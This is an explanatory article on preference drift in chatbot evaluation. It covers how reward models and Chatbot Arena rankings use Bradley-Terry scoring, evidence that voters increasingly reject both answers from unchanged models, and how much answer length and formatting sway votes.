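# Evidence that people's tastes in chatbot answers change over time

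## How chatbot answers are rated, and what would count as a change of taste

Human judgements shape much of the way chatbots such as ChatGPT answer. During training, people read two answers to the same prompt (the text a user types in) and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to give more answers like the ones people pick. After release, members of the public also compare answers on websites that use their votes to produce widely quoted rankings of chatbots. The records from both activities are called preference data. Each record contains a prompt, two or more answers to it, and the answer a person chose.

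A developer can train a chatbot on comparisons that paid raters made months earlier, and a ranking can mix this week's votes with last year's. Both practices work if people would judge the same answers the same way today. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training from human feedback, Nathan Lambert lists drift "during and after labeling" among the reasons a single fixed score is a poor description of what people want. Measuring how large this drift is, and whether it involves taste at all, is difficult because average votes also change for many reasons that don't involve anyone changing their mind.

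### From one choice to a reward model

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the same course, gives an example of a preference pair. The prompt asks for one sentence explaining why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the other says only that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". A rater picks the first. Some collection forms ask for more than a pick, such as a rating on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but developers usually reduce the rating to a chosen and a rejected answer before training. Lambert's course textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of them can be wrong.

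A reward model is a model that developers train on preference data so that it scores answers as people would. In the usual build it is a language model with one extra layer, which puts out a single number for each answer. To get from numbers to choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

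P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and exp(-1) is about 0.37, so A should win 1/1.37, or about 73%, of comparisons. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives A about 95%.

Developers use the same formula to train the reward model on raters' choices. For each pair, the model scores both answers, the formula converts the difference into a probability for the choice the rater made, and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over all the pairs, usually in a single pass, since more passes risk fitting quirks of the data. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with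 a further penalty for differing too much from the original chatbot.

Adding 5 to every score changes none of the formula's predictions, because the differences between scores stay the same. A reward model of this kind therefore has no zero point that marks an acceptable answer. If every user became far more demanding but still preferred the same answer in every pair, a reward model trained on the new choices would be the same as the old one. If users began to prefer shorter answers, the new model would be different, and the old one would predict their choices less accurately.

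### From votes to a ranking

An arena is a public site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. The best known opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research organization LMSYS. It later became a company, LMArena, and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the voting process. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation until one model seems better, and then votes for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote. The designers asked for comparisons instead of scores because they found it difficult to set one consistent grading scheme for so many different people. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

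The ranking also uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but with one score per model instead of one per answer. Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, giving extra weight to pairs of models that the site seldom shows so that the choice of match-ups does not bias the ranking. It then rescales the scores to the range of chess ratings, which Arena describes as a purely cosmetic step. On this scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in the stronger model's favor, and with a 100-point lead the stronger model should win about 64% of the time.

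*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) compares a score computed in one batch from all the votes with a running score updated after every vote. The running score adapts when the mix of votes changes, but it never settles on a fixed value. The batch score does not adapt, so a batch ranking over two years of votes is a kind of average over those years, and anyone looking for a change has to split the votes by date.

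### Relative and absolute verdicts, taste and standard

The buttons in an arena record different kinds of judgement. "A is better" is a relative verdict, which compares two answers. "Both are bad" and the thumbs-down in an ordinary chat window are absolute verdicts, which judge whether an answer is good enough. An absolute verdict depends on the person's standard, which is the quality an answer must reach before that person accepts it.

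Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) present a small model of this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. A voter perceives some quality in each answer and holds a threshold. If the better answer falls short of the threshold, the voter presses "both are bad"; otherwise the voter picks the better one. Suppose a voter rates answer A at 6 and answer B at 4. With a threshold of 5, the voter picks A. If the threshold rises to 7, the voter rejects both answers while still thinking A is better. A voter who starts to notice errors may also reject both at the old threshold of 5, because A now seems like a 4 and B a 2. Chen and colleagues concede that votes cannot distinguish a higher threshold from closer reading, and they count both as a rising standard.

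Taste is the weight, positive or negative, that a person gives to a feature of an answer, such as length or warmth. For example, a reader might score an answer by its accuracy plus a bonus for every hundred words. Answer A has an accuracy of 3 and is 400 words long, while answer B has an accuracy of 4 and is 100 words long. With a bonus of 0.5, A scores 5.0 and B scores 4.5, and A gets 62% of the votes under the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reader comes to care less about length and the bonus falls to 0.2, the scores become 3.8 and 4.2, and A's share drops to 40%. If the reader's taste instead stayed the same, with a bonus of 0.5, but the score needed to pass rose to 5.5, both answers would fail and A would still score higher than B.

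Either change would be preference drift, meaning a lasting change over time in how people would judge the same answers. But a rise in thumbs-down or "both are bad" votes is not by itself evidence that people have come to like long or warm answers less. The two changes also can't be separated completely. With a higher bar, fewer comparisons produce a winner, and if the ones that drop out were unusually close or unusually lopsided, the stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes will shift even if no tastes have changed.

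### Why the average vote can move when no taste has

The simplest cause of a shift in the votes is a change in who votes. Suppose that 70% of an arena's voters pick the longer of two answers 65% of the time, and the other 30% pick it 40% of the time. The longer answer wins 0.70 × 65 + 0.30 × 40 = 57.5% of the votes. A year later, the first group makes up only 40% of voters, and both groups have the same habits as before. The longer answer now wins 0.40 × 65 + 0.60 × 40 = 50%. An analyst who saw only the totals would report that the public had come to like longer answers less, although no voter's taste had changed. A change in the mix of voters can also hide a real change in taste. If the first group then grew from 40% to 70% of voters while every voter became 7.5 percentage points less likely to pick the longer answer, the longer answer would still win 50% of the votes.

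This is composition change, a shift in who votes or what they ask. A change in prompts can cause it as easily as a change in voters, since the same person may want a long travel plan but a short answer when converting miles to kilometres. In September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that an image model known as nano-banana had brought a wave of new traffic to the site. People were asking for pictures in a part of the site where image output was not switched on, so LMArena began filtering those prompts out of that part's ranking. The weighting described above corrects for which models are paired, but not for who votes or what they ask.

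The answers that people compare also change. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows the company to retire a model once a newer one in the same series exists, and to show new and leading models more often. An answer that looked thorough next to other chatbots' answers in 2023 can look thin next to those from 2026. Chen and colleagues cite a similar argument from Singh and colleagues' *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), that old comparisons stop representing present performance as prompts shift and models retire.

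Saturation, the shrinking value of more of a feature when there is already much of it, is harder to spot because it affects votes in much the same way as a change of taste. Suppose that every doubling of length adds 0.3 to an answer's score, in every year. A 400-word answer then beats a 200-word answer 57% of the time, while a 1,000-word answer beats an 800-word answer only 52% of the time. If the answers on an arena grow from the first range into the second, 200 extra words add less to an answer's score than they did. An analyst who estimates the effect of length on votes, as LMSYS (2024) began to do for its ranking, could then find that effect shrinking even though voters' taste has not changed.

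The design of the voting page may also affect how people rate answers. Lambert's textbook describes designing such interfaces as more of an art than a science and says few have studied how subtle changes affect users; even speed matters, since people can think a model less intelligent when it replies too fast. Chen and colleagues count 56 changes to the code of Arena's battle page between May 2023 and August 2024, eleven of them large. By 2025 the site let people cast several votes in one session, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* implies that about 30% of votes were the second or later in their session; one was the 118th.

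*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists instructions and fatigue among the influences on paid raters' labels, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to counter what it calls annotator drift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) analyzes how raters' temporary states of mind affect a reward model. If these states pull raters in random directions around a stable preference, they add ordinary noise, whose effect fades as the data grow. But if many raters share the same state, such as fatigue at the end of a long shift, the model learns a mixture of the choices they make when rested and when tired.

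The same person may rate the same answer differently on two occasions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined repeated ratings in PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One person rated the same neutral reply to a question about Kanye West as a role model 87 one time and 54 another. Only one of the inconsistencies in that analysis looked like a genuine instability of preference, and more than half concerned exchanges such as a greeting, about which nobody has much of a preference. Retest noise is disagreement between a person's two ratings that reflects no lasting change.

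### What a convincing test needs

To distinguish a change of taste from these other causes, a convincing test would have the same people, or a comparable sample, rate the same answers blind at dates far apart.

A shared product name does not guarantee that people are judging the same answers, because the model behind the name can change. LMSYS's blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) acknowledges that LMSYS for a time combined votes for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, in a passage about users who suspected that the newer one had got worse. Using a frozen model, one that does not change between the first vote and the last, removes that problem. But a frozen model still writes new answers to new prompts, so Chen and colleagues regard saved pairs of prompt and answer as a stricter basis for comparison. Blind rating matters because a judge who knows that an answer comes from last year's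 model, or from any AI, may be influenced by the model's reputation as well as the text.

Asking the same people again rules out differences caused by a change in who is asked. But people remember, tire and drop out, and someone who has rated answers for months is no longer an ordinary user. A fresh sample avoids these problems if researchers recruit it the same way as the first. The gap between dates must be long enough for any brief reaction to novelty to wear off. Repeating the test after a short gap is also useful as a baseline. If 20% of verdicts flip within a week, the same rate after a year is not evidence of a change in taste unless most of the flips go in the same direction.

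Chen and colleagues suggest adding a forced choice and a separate judgement of acceptability to every comparison, to distinguish taste from standards. To test causes, they propose an experiment in which people use stronger or weaker AI on matched tasks, rate the same saved pairs of answers, and return for a delayed follow-up.

The available evidence comes in several kinds, and each can meet some of the conditions.

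| Evidence | Same answers | Blind | Same or comparable people | Dates far apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes on frozen models | Same models, new prompts | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Weight of length and formatting in arena votes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Word counts and public complaints about AI phrasing | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reading experiments | Yes | If the source is hidden | Within one experiment | Only with a repeat |
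| Studies that follow the same people | If designed so | If designed so | Yes | Usually weeks |

The first row is marked "partly" because Arena's log identifies voters by network address, which tracks a device or connection rather than a person. In the last row's studies, researchers know which person gave each answer. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), for instance, took the same participants through several sessions, trained a model on each person's answers from one session, and checked whether the model's errors grew over that person's later answers.

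## Blind votes on models that did not change

Users have complained about almost every popular chatbot that it got worse in the months after its release. *The AI Blues*, from the technology publisher O'Reilly, asked whether AI was really declining or people were getting pickier. Everyday use gives no clear answer, because companies change the model behind a product name while users gain experience and move on to harder tasks. *Revisiting "Intelligence Drift"*, an essay on the website ignorance.ai, concludes that both explanations are partly right. Data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, revealed real faults, while other complaints reflect changed expectations and selective memory.

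Blind votes on models that did not change avoid much of this difficulty. In a November 2026 preprint, Chen and colleagues analyzed 1.26 million such votes from Chatbot Arena. Voters rejected both answers more and more often. When they picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

### How the comparison works

In August 2024 LMSYS published a log of the site's votes so that others could recompute its ranking. Chen and colleagues used the votes from 1 May 2023, two days after the site added its "both are bad" button, to 14 August 2024. They counted 106 of the 129 models in the log as frozen: 33 dated versions that their makers offer as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 open-weight models, which their developers published once as fixed files. They left out the other 23, such as gemini-pro, because those names could refer to a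 changing model. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of frozen models, from about 398,000 voter identifiers.

In the threshold model, a voter presses "both are bad" when even the better answer falls short of the voter's standard. For a pair of frozen models, such votes can become more common because voters' standards have risen or because the answers have become worse, for example because prompts got harder or a company changed how it runs the model. Chen and colleagues test the possible causes of worse answers one by one and attribute the rest of the increase to the voters.

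The main calculation is a regression, which fits a straight line through the votes on each pair:

B = a_pair + b × months + c × features + error

B is 1 for a "both are bad" vote and 0 for any other. The features are optional details of the prompt, such as its language. The term a_pair is a fixed effect, a separate constant for each pair of models, and b is the monthly change shared by all pairs.

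The constant for each pair matters because the site keeps replacing its models. Suppose that in 2023 it mostly shows a weak pair whose answers voters reject 30% of the time, and in 2024 mostly a strong pair with a rejection rate of 10%. The overall share of rejections falls steeply even though voters' tastes have not changed. The constants remove this difference between pairs, so b reflects only month-to-month changes in each pair's rejection rate.

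Votes in the same week also tend to move together, for example after a news event or a temporary change to the site. Allowing for this makes the estimate of b less certain, raising its standard error from 0.07 to 0.18.

### More rejections but the same winners

The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and the average share was 17.1%. A simpler comparison without a regression gives a similar result. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, and the weighted average went from 15.5% to 23.3%, with about five months between the early and late votes. The fourteen include pairs of small open models as well as GPT-4 against Claude 2.0, two of the best models of 2023.

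If the perceived quality of the better answer is normally distributed across votes, a rejection rate of 15.5% puts the threshold for rejection 1.02 standard deviations below the average, and a rate of 23.3% puts it 0.73 below. The standard would therefore have risen by about 0.29 standard deviations. The same rise would take one pair from 5% rejections to about 9% and another from 40% to about 51%, so a change in percentage points is a rough guide to how far standards have moved.

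The extra rejections replaced votes for one of the two answers, while the share of ties hardly changed. Among the votes with a winner, Chen and colleagues measured how often the stronger model won when the two models' ratings differed by at least 20 points. In 2024 it won 66.5% of the time, with a monthly trend of 0.00 percentage points and a standard error of 0.13. Over the seven and a half months of 2024 in the log, that is consistent with a change of at most about 1.9 percentage points in either direction, while rejections rose by about 14 percentage points.

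These figures also count against careless voting as the cause. Zhao, Rush and Goyal warn in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that poor-quality votes can corrupt an arena's ranking even if they make up only 10% of votes. But people who click at random choose "tie" as often as "both are bad" and pull the stronger model's share of decisive votes toward 50%, and neither pattern appeared in 2024.

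Across the site, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. According to the ratings, a typical model from August 2024 should have scored 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Chen and colleagues compare this to a treadmill, because the models kept improving while voters rejected their answers about as often as before.

The straight-line estimate probably overstates the long-run pace. In the month-by-month estimates, rejections for the same pairs were 6.5 points above their May 2023 level in December 2023 and 17.8 points above it in August 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. Most of the votes (92%) came in 2024, and the typical vote concerned a pair that stayed on the site for only about two months, so most of the long trend comes from joining many short, overlapping stretches. For the few pairs with votes spread over at least six months, the rise was 1.10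 points a month, equivalent to about 13 points a year, compared with the roughly 21 points a year that Chen and colleagues calculate from their main estimate.

### Prompts, servers and the voting page

Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation in 28 ways to see if something other than the voters could explain the rise. The estimates range from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month, and all but one are statistically significant. The table gives some of the estimates.

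| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points a month | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| All, allowing for recorded features of the prompt and conversation | 1.57 | 0.15 |
| Easy English prompts with a single answer | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Open-weight models | 2.12 | 0.29 |
| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
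| Within periods between 11 large page changes | 2.61 | 0.48 |
| Within periods between all 56 page changes | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Without the last week | 1.56 | 0.17 |

The recorded features of a prompt include its language and length, whether it involves code or mathematics, and seven tags for qualities such as complexity and domain knowledge. A language model assigned the tags afterwards, using the same criteria for old and new prompts. Controlling for these features barely changes the estimate. But the tags are coarse. Two requests can both be tagged as complex coding problems even if one is far harder, and the log doesn't include the text needed to check. The closest test uses prompts that many people sent, which might include common greetings or puzzles. For these prompts, the rise was 1.61 points a month with a standard error of 0.96, which is too uncertain to rule out no change.

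Chen and colleagues also calculate how much the unrecorded features would have to matter to account for the whole rise. The recorded ones explain only 2% of the variation in votes within pairs, and they lower the estimated rise from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. If recorded and unrecorded features together explained 10%, and the unrecorded ones were as closely tied to the passing months as the recorded ones, the rise would still be 0.98 points a month. It would disappear only if the features together explained 23%. This is fairly reassuring, though it assumes that hidden difficulty behaves like the difficulty the tags capture.

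A model with a fixed version can still give different answers if its host adds a hidden instruction or lowers the limit on answer length. To check for this, Chen and colleagues tracked the length of each model's answers. Only eight of the 40 models they could check passed as stable. Answers from Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, got about 6% longer each month, and those from Claude 3 Opus got about 3% shorter. For pairs of stable models, the rise in rejections was about a third smaller than the main estimate. Changes in how models are hosted may therefore account for part of the trend, although a shift in prompts could also affect both answer length and rejections. Length is an incomplete check because answers can get worse without getting longer or shorter. But the rise appears in models from many companies, and for falling quality to explain it, all of them would have had to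 let quality fall over the same months.

The estimates vary most in the tests of the voting page. Giving each period between large changes to the page's code its own constant removes any jump at a change and leaves a rise of 2.61 points a month within periods. With a constant for each of the much shorter periods between all 56 changes, the rise is 1.03 points a month. The jumps at the eleven large changes average 1.6 points, ignoring direction, the same as at comparison dates Chen and colleagues picked when no large change took place. The dates of the changes come from the code's public history, and some changes may have gone online later.

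Around 7 August 2024, rejections on frozen pairs jumped by 8.7 points, as much as five months of the main trend, and the jump remains unexplained. Traffic rose from about 5,800 votes a day to 7,500, and a new top-rated ChatGPT model was added to the site. Rejections had also jumped by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May. Gradually rising standards would not produce a jump as sudden as the one in August, but new visitors or different prompts could, and the recorded features might not capture those changes. Excluding the week of the August jump, the overall rise is still 1.56 points a month. But the jump shows that this measure can change a lot for reasons other than a slow change in voters.

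### Returning voters and newcomers

The early visitors to Chatbot Arena may have been enthusiasts and the later ones harder to please. To remove the effect of such a change in who voted, Chen and colleagues gave each voter identifier its own constant, which compares voters with themselves. They used the 24,508 identifiers with votes at least a month apart, which make up about 6% of all identifiers and account for 29% of the votes. Rejections by the same identifier rose by 1.90 points a month. A stricter version compares an identifier's votes on the same pair of models more than a month apart. It uses only 11,642 votes and gives a rise of 2.30 points, with a standard error of 0.68.

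Newcomers also became more likely to reject both answers. In the first recorded vote from each identifier, Chen and colleagues found that rejections of the same pair rose by 1.25 points for each month later that a voter arrived. A voter who arrived in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than one who arrived in May 2023. Practice on the site cannot explain this, since these voters had no earlier recorded votes. They may have brought higher standards from using chatbots elsewhere, but the people who joined in 2024 may also have differed from earlier voters in other ways.

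The identifiers come from network addresses, which weakens both comparisons. Many people in an office or university can share one address, so votes from a single identifier months apart may come from different people. A regular voter with a new internet connection also looks like a newcomer. The result for returning voters could therefore partly reflect a change in who was voting, and the newcomers could include some experienced voters. Separating changes in taste from changes in who votes would require a panel of known people.

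### Rising expectations as an explanation

Chen and colleagues draw on two psychological theories. According to expectation-confirmation theory, people's satisfaction with a product depends on how it performs compared with what they expected, and a disappointment affects satisfaction more than a pleasant surprise of the same size. Researchers usually apply the theory to expectations about one product. Blind voters don't know which model wrote an answer, so if expectations explain the trend, they must be expectations of chatbots in general.

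Harry Helson's 1964 adaptation-level theory fits this case better. Under this theory, people judge things against a reference level built up from all their past experience of similar things. As chatbots improve, the reference level rises, and an old model's answer seems worse than it did. Someone who has spent six months with a better chatbot at work may reject an answer from the original GPT-4 that would have impressed them in 2023. The theory could also explain why choices between two answers would hold steady, since a person who can see both does not need a remembered standard to say which is better.

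Ratings can also become more lenient over time. Chen and colleagues cite research on an online labor market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in the quality of the work. The direction of the drift on Arena therefore needs its own explanation.

A strong answer might also make the next one look poor by contrast. Chen and colleagues compared voters who saw a strong model just before judging a frozen pair with voters who saw a weak one. The site, not the voter, chose which models appeared. For every 100 extra rating points in the better model from the previous vote, the chance of a rejection fell by 0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. When they compared votes by the same person, it fell by 0.25 points, so if anything a strong model made voters slightly milder. These results count against a momentary contrast effect. They are consistent with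 slow adaptation, but also with the models on the site having no influence on people's standards.

The log does not record which other chatbots the voters used, so it cannot show that better AI raised anyone's standards. The average strength of the models in the log rose almost linearly over time (correlation 0.99), so any other influence that grew steadily from 2023 to 2024 would fit the votes equally well. For example, people may have learned to spot typical errors or become more willing to press the "both are bad" button. Within the same month, votes from people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to be "both are bad" than those from less experienced people. Part of the rise in these votes may therefore come from practice at judging chatbots, though the rise among returning voters was still 1.50 points a month after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the number of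 earlier votes.

Votes alone cannot distinguish closer reading from a higher threshold for accepting an answer, so Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws. Voters who had only become more careful would reject more of the flawed answers but still accept sound, plain ones, whereas voters with a higher threshold would reject more of both.

### Correcting the drift with reference pairs

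If voters become harsher toward all models at once, votes on some models can show how much to correct the votes on others. Suppose rejections on one model's pairs rise from 12% to 18% over four months, while rejections on pairs without that model rise by 5 points. Subtracting those 5 points leaves a 1-point rise that may be specific to that model.

Chen and colleagues tested this on the 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Rejections rose significantly for 17 of them, by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18. Someone tracking each model separately would have concluded that 17 unchanged models had got worse. For each model, Chen and colleagues then estimated the monthly shift from pairs without that model and subtracted it. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

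The test is convincing evidence that the models shared a drift, so separate faults in individual models are an unlikely explanation. But it does not show that the cause lay in the voters. If everyone had started sending harder prompts, or a redesign had made the button more prominent, rejections would have risen on all pairs together, and the same subtraction would have removed the rise.

A company that wants to know if its own model has declined can use the correction whatever the cause, as long as the reference models receive similar prompts and voters. LMArena anchors its rankings more simply, by holding one frozen model, Mixtral 8x7B, at a score of 1114 and measuring the others against it. This keeps relative scores comparable across dates but doesn't show how many people find the answers acceptable. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing corrected and uncorrected rejection rates side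 by side, because people's needs may have grown, and a correction would hide that.

### What the stable winners leave open

The stronger model's steady share of votes in 2024 makes a large loss of agreement about which models are stronger unlikely, but it does not rule out changes in why people prefer them. Suppose two pairs of models receive equal numbers of decisive votes. The stronger model wins 72% in the pair where it writes longer answers and 61% in the pair where it writes shorter ones, for an average of 66.5%. If voters come to care less about length, the figures might move to 67% and 66%, and the average would still be 66.5%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled figure can hide changes in opposite directions. They also could not look for changes in taste for tone or formatting, because they did not have the text of the answers.

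The stronger model's share also changed in 2023, falling to 9.4 points below its May level during the first months and staying 4.1 to 6.0 points below it from December onward. Chen and colleagues give this little weight because there were few votes on a small set of early models. But subtracting the 2024 votes from the total leaves about 59,000 decisive votes for 2023, so the fall may not be due to chance. It could reflect a change in taste, prompts that gave the stronger models less of an advantage, or less careful voting. The trend for the whole period, a rise of 0.13 points a month with a standard error of 0.13, does not show the fall because most of the votes are from 2024.

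Rising rejections can also change the ranking scores even when people keep choosing the same winners. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question how arenas should interpret a draw, which ordinarily adjusts both models' ratings. Chen and colleagues' ratings count a tie or a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of decisive votes, and these make up 70% of all votes. It scores 62% overall, which corresponds to a lead of about 83 rating points. If voters become harder to satisfy and decisive votes fall to 56%, a drop about as large as the one in 2024, it scores 59% and its lead shrinks to about 66 points.

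### The lower share of rejections in 2025

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a study of demand for chatbots, reports that the share of "both are bad" votes for English prompts fell from 18.8% in June–August 2024 to 11.4% in April–July 2025. This later drop seems at first to contradict the rising trend.

These figures cover whatever models the site offered at the time, so they can be compared with the treadmill figures but not with the trend for frozen pairs. Caoui counts 55 models in the first period, 52 in the second and 103 in total, so only four appeared in both. A fall from 18.8% to 11.4% could mean that chatbots improved faster than people's standards rose, or that those standards stopped rising or even fell.

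If standards had kept rising by 1.71 points a month for the roughly eleven months between the two periods, the rejection rate for unchanged models would have climbed by almost 19 points, to nearly 38%. Better models would then have had to lower the rate by about 26 points to reach 11.4%. Between May 2023 and August 2024, a longer period, better models offset only about 17 points. This makes it doubtful that the drift continued at the same rate, but the comparison is rough because the site and its use had also changed.

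LMArena launched a new interface on 27 May 2025, in the middle of Caoui's second period. People could now ask a follow-up question after voting, and the site passed the winning answer to the next two models as part of the conversation. In later votes, people could therefore be comparing answers that built on one they had already chosen.

The mix of prompts also changed. The share about mathematics fell from 11.3% to 4.1%, while the share about practical guidance rose from 10.1% to 19.0%. Caoui does not give rejection rates by topic, but if people rejected both answers to 40% of mathematics prompts and 15% of others, the drop in mathematics would explain less than 2 points of the 7.4-point fall. The change in topics is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 2025 data also cannot show whether the same people became more lenient, because they identify users only within a single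 session.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Chen and colleagues' analysis or a scholarly reply to it. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita covered the preprint in November 2026 but wrongly reported, in *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, that users had stopped telling better answers from worse ones. The votes needed for a longer test may already exist. Arena has collected more than 5.5 million votes on text answers since 2023, about three times as many as in the log that Chen and colleagues used, according to a summary of a conference talk by Arena's Peter Gostev (AI Engineer, 2026). Enough votes on frozen models that stayed on the site after August 2024, together with the prompts, would show whether rejections kept rising.

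## How much length and formatting count in arena votes

In 2024, people on Chatbot Arena kept choosing the stronger model, but their reasons may have changed. Analysts need the text of the answers, or at least counts of their words and formatting, to look for a change in people's taste for length or formatting. Since August 2024, the site's operators have used such counts to estimate how much length and formatting help an answer win.

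The estimated effect of length on votes was almost the same in April 2025 as in August 2024, although answers on the site had become much longer. A large change in taste over those months is therefore unlikely. A moderate change is harder to rule out, because the two estimates used different methods and extra length seems to help less when answers are already long.

### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced a method called style control. Users had wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked so low. In the ordinary ranking, the difference between two models' scores sets the chance that one beats the other. Style control adds terms for how the two answers differ in style:

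P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(s_A - s_B + g1·z1 + g2·z2 + g3·z3 + g4·z4)))

Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores. The four z terms measure how far answer A exceeds answer B in length, headers, lists and bold text. Each g is a style coefficient, the estimated effect of one of these features on the odds of winning. Software estimates the coefficients and scores together.

LMSYS measures length in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. It expresses the difference in length between two answers as (A - B)/(A + B), where A and B are their token counts. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gets a value of 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. LMSYS then rescales the values so that their standard deviation across votes is 1. With a length coefficient of 0.249, an advantage of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning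 by exp(0.249), or 1.28. If two models were otherwise evenly matched, the answer that was longer by one standard deviation would win 56% of the votes.

Because every model has its own score, the length coefficient depends on how votes vary within a pair of models. Suppose model A usually writes twice as much as model B. If A wins more often when its answer is three times as long, and less often when the two answers are equally long, length gets a positive coefficient. The calculation also applies that coefficient to A's usual extra length, which lowers A's score. In August 2024 this adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth.

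A style coefficient reflects more than taste. LMSYS points out that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, so voters who care only about accuracy may seem to like length. If the extra length in newer models' answers came from padding rather than reasoning, the coefficient would fall even though those voters' tastes had not changed.

### The coefficients in August 2024 and April 2025

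In April 2025, LMArena published a second set of coefficients in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues. The length coefficient was 4% lower than in August 2024, and the formatting coefficients were small both times.

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |

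A length advantage of one standard deviation raised an answer's odds of winning by 28% in the earlier estimate and 27% in the later one. No formatting feature raised them by more than about 3%. The effect of formatting looks this small partly because longer answers tend to contain more formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the August 2024 calculation, the coefficients rose from 0.031 to 0.111 for lists and from 0.019 to 0.056 for bold text.

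The length coefficient also depends on the choice of controls. When LMSYS left out the formatting controls, the coefficient for August 2024 rose from 0.249 to 0.267, a bigger change than the fall between August 2024 and April 2025. The April calculation also added controls for emoji and tone, so the small fall may have nothing to do with the voters.

Rescaling also means that a coefficient can change when voters' tastes have not, because it gives the effect of one standard deviation, which depends on the models in the sample. If voters respond to a given proportional difference in length exactly as before, but competing answers become more alike in length and the standard deviation shrinks by a tenth, the coefficient also shrinks by a tenth.

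The two estimates may also share many votes. Neither publication gives the dates of the votes behind its coefficients, and a batch ranking pools old votes with new ones. If votes from the first estimate made up 60% of the second, a pooled coefficient of 0.238 would imply about 0.22 for the newer votes alone, a fall of 11% instead of 4%.

In July 2025, LMArena plotted its style coefficients over time and described them as "fairly stable". A single analysis like this is more direct evidence than two separate publications. But LMArena published the plot without a table of values and used votes from 17 April to 25 July. If the weight of length were falling by 10% a year, it would fall by less than 3% in that time, which would be easy to miss on a chart.

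Voters on another platform also favored long answers later that year. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on blind comparisons that occasionally appear during people's ordinary chats. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while an answer 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These are raw rates, so they also reflect the strength of the models that write long answers.

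### How the answers changed

The answers changed far more than the coefficients. Between the two periods Caoui compares, in mid-2024 and mid-2025, the average answer grew 77%, from 563 to 995 tokens. Bold passages rose from 6.2 to 17.9 per answer, and bullet points from 5.0 to 14.5. The share of answers with tables rose from 2% to 10%, and the share with emoji from 2% to 15%.

Caoui also estimates voters' tastes, using 85,257 votes. In his model, the value of an answer depends on its length, formatting, readability and tone, as well as the quality of the chatbot that wrote it. The weight of each feature can vary with the prompt and the voter. But the model has no separate weights for 2024 and 2025, so the results cannot show whether voters' taste for length changed. If the average weight on length had been 0.8 in 2024 and 0.6 in 2025, the estimate would be near 0.7.

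In an extension, Caoui lets the threshold at which voters reject both answers vary over time, and he reports that his results hold. This could allow for voters' standards rising, but not for a change in how much weight they give to length.

Caoui's main result depends on tastes staying constant. He calculates that the benefit of chatbots to the average user rose by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025, depending on whether people switch freely between companies. He attributes about 40% of the rise to changes in style, including length. If people came to care less about length as answers grew longer, style would have contributed less than he estimates.

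### Extra length counts for less in long answers

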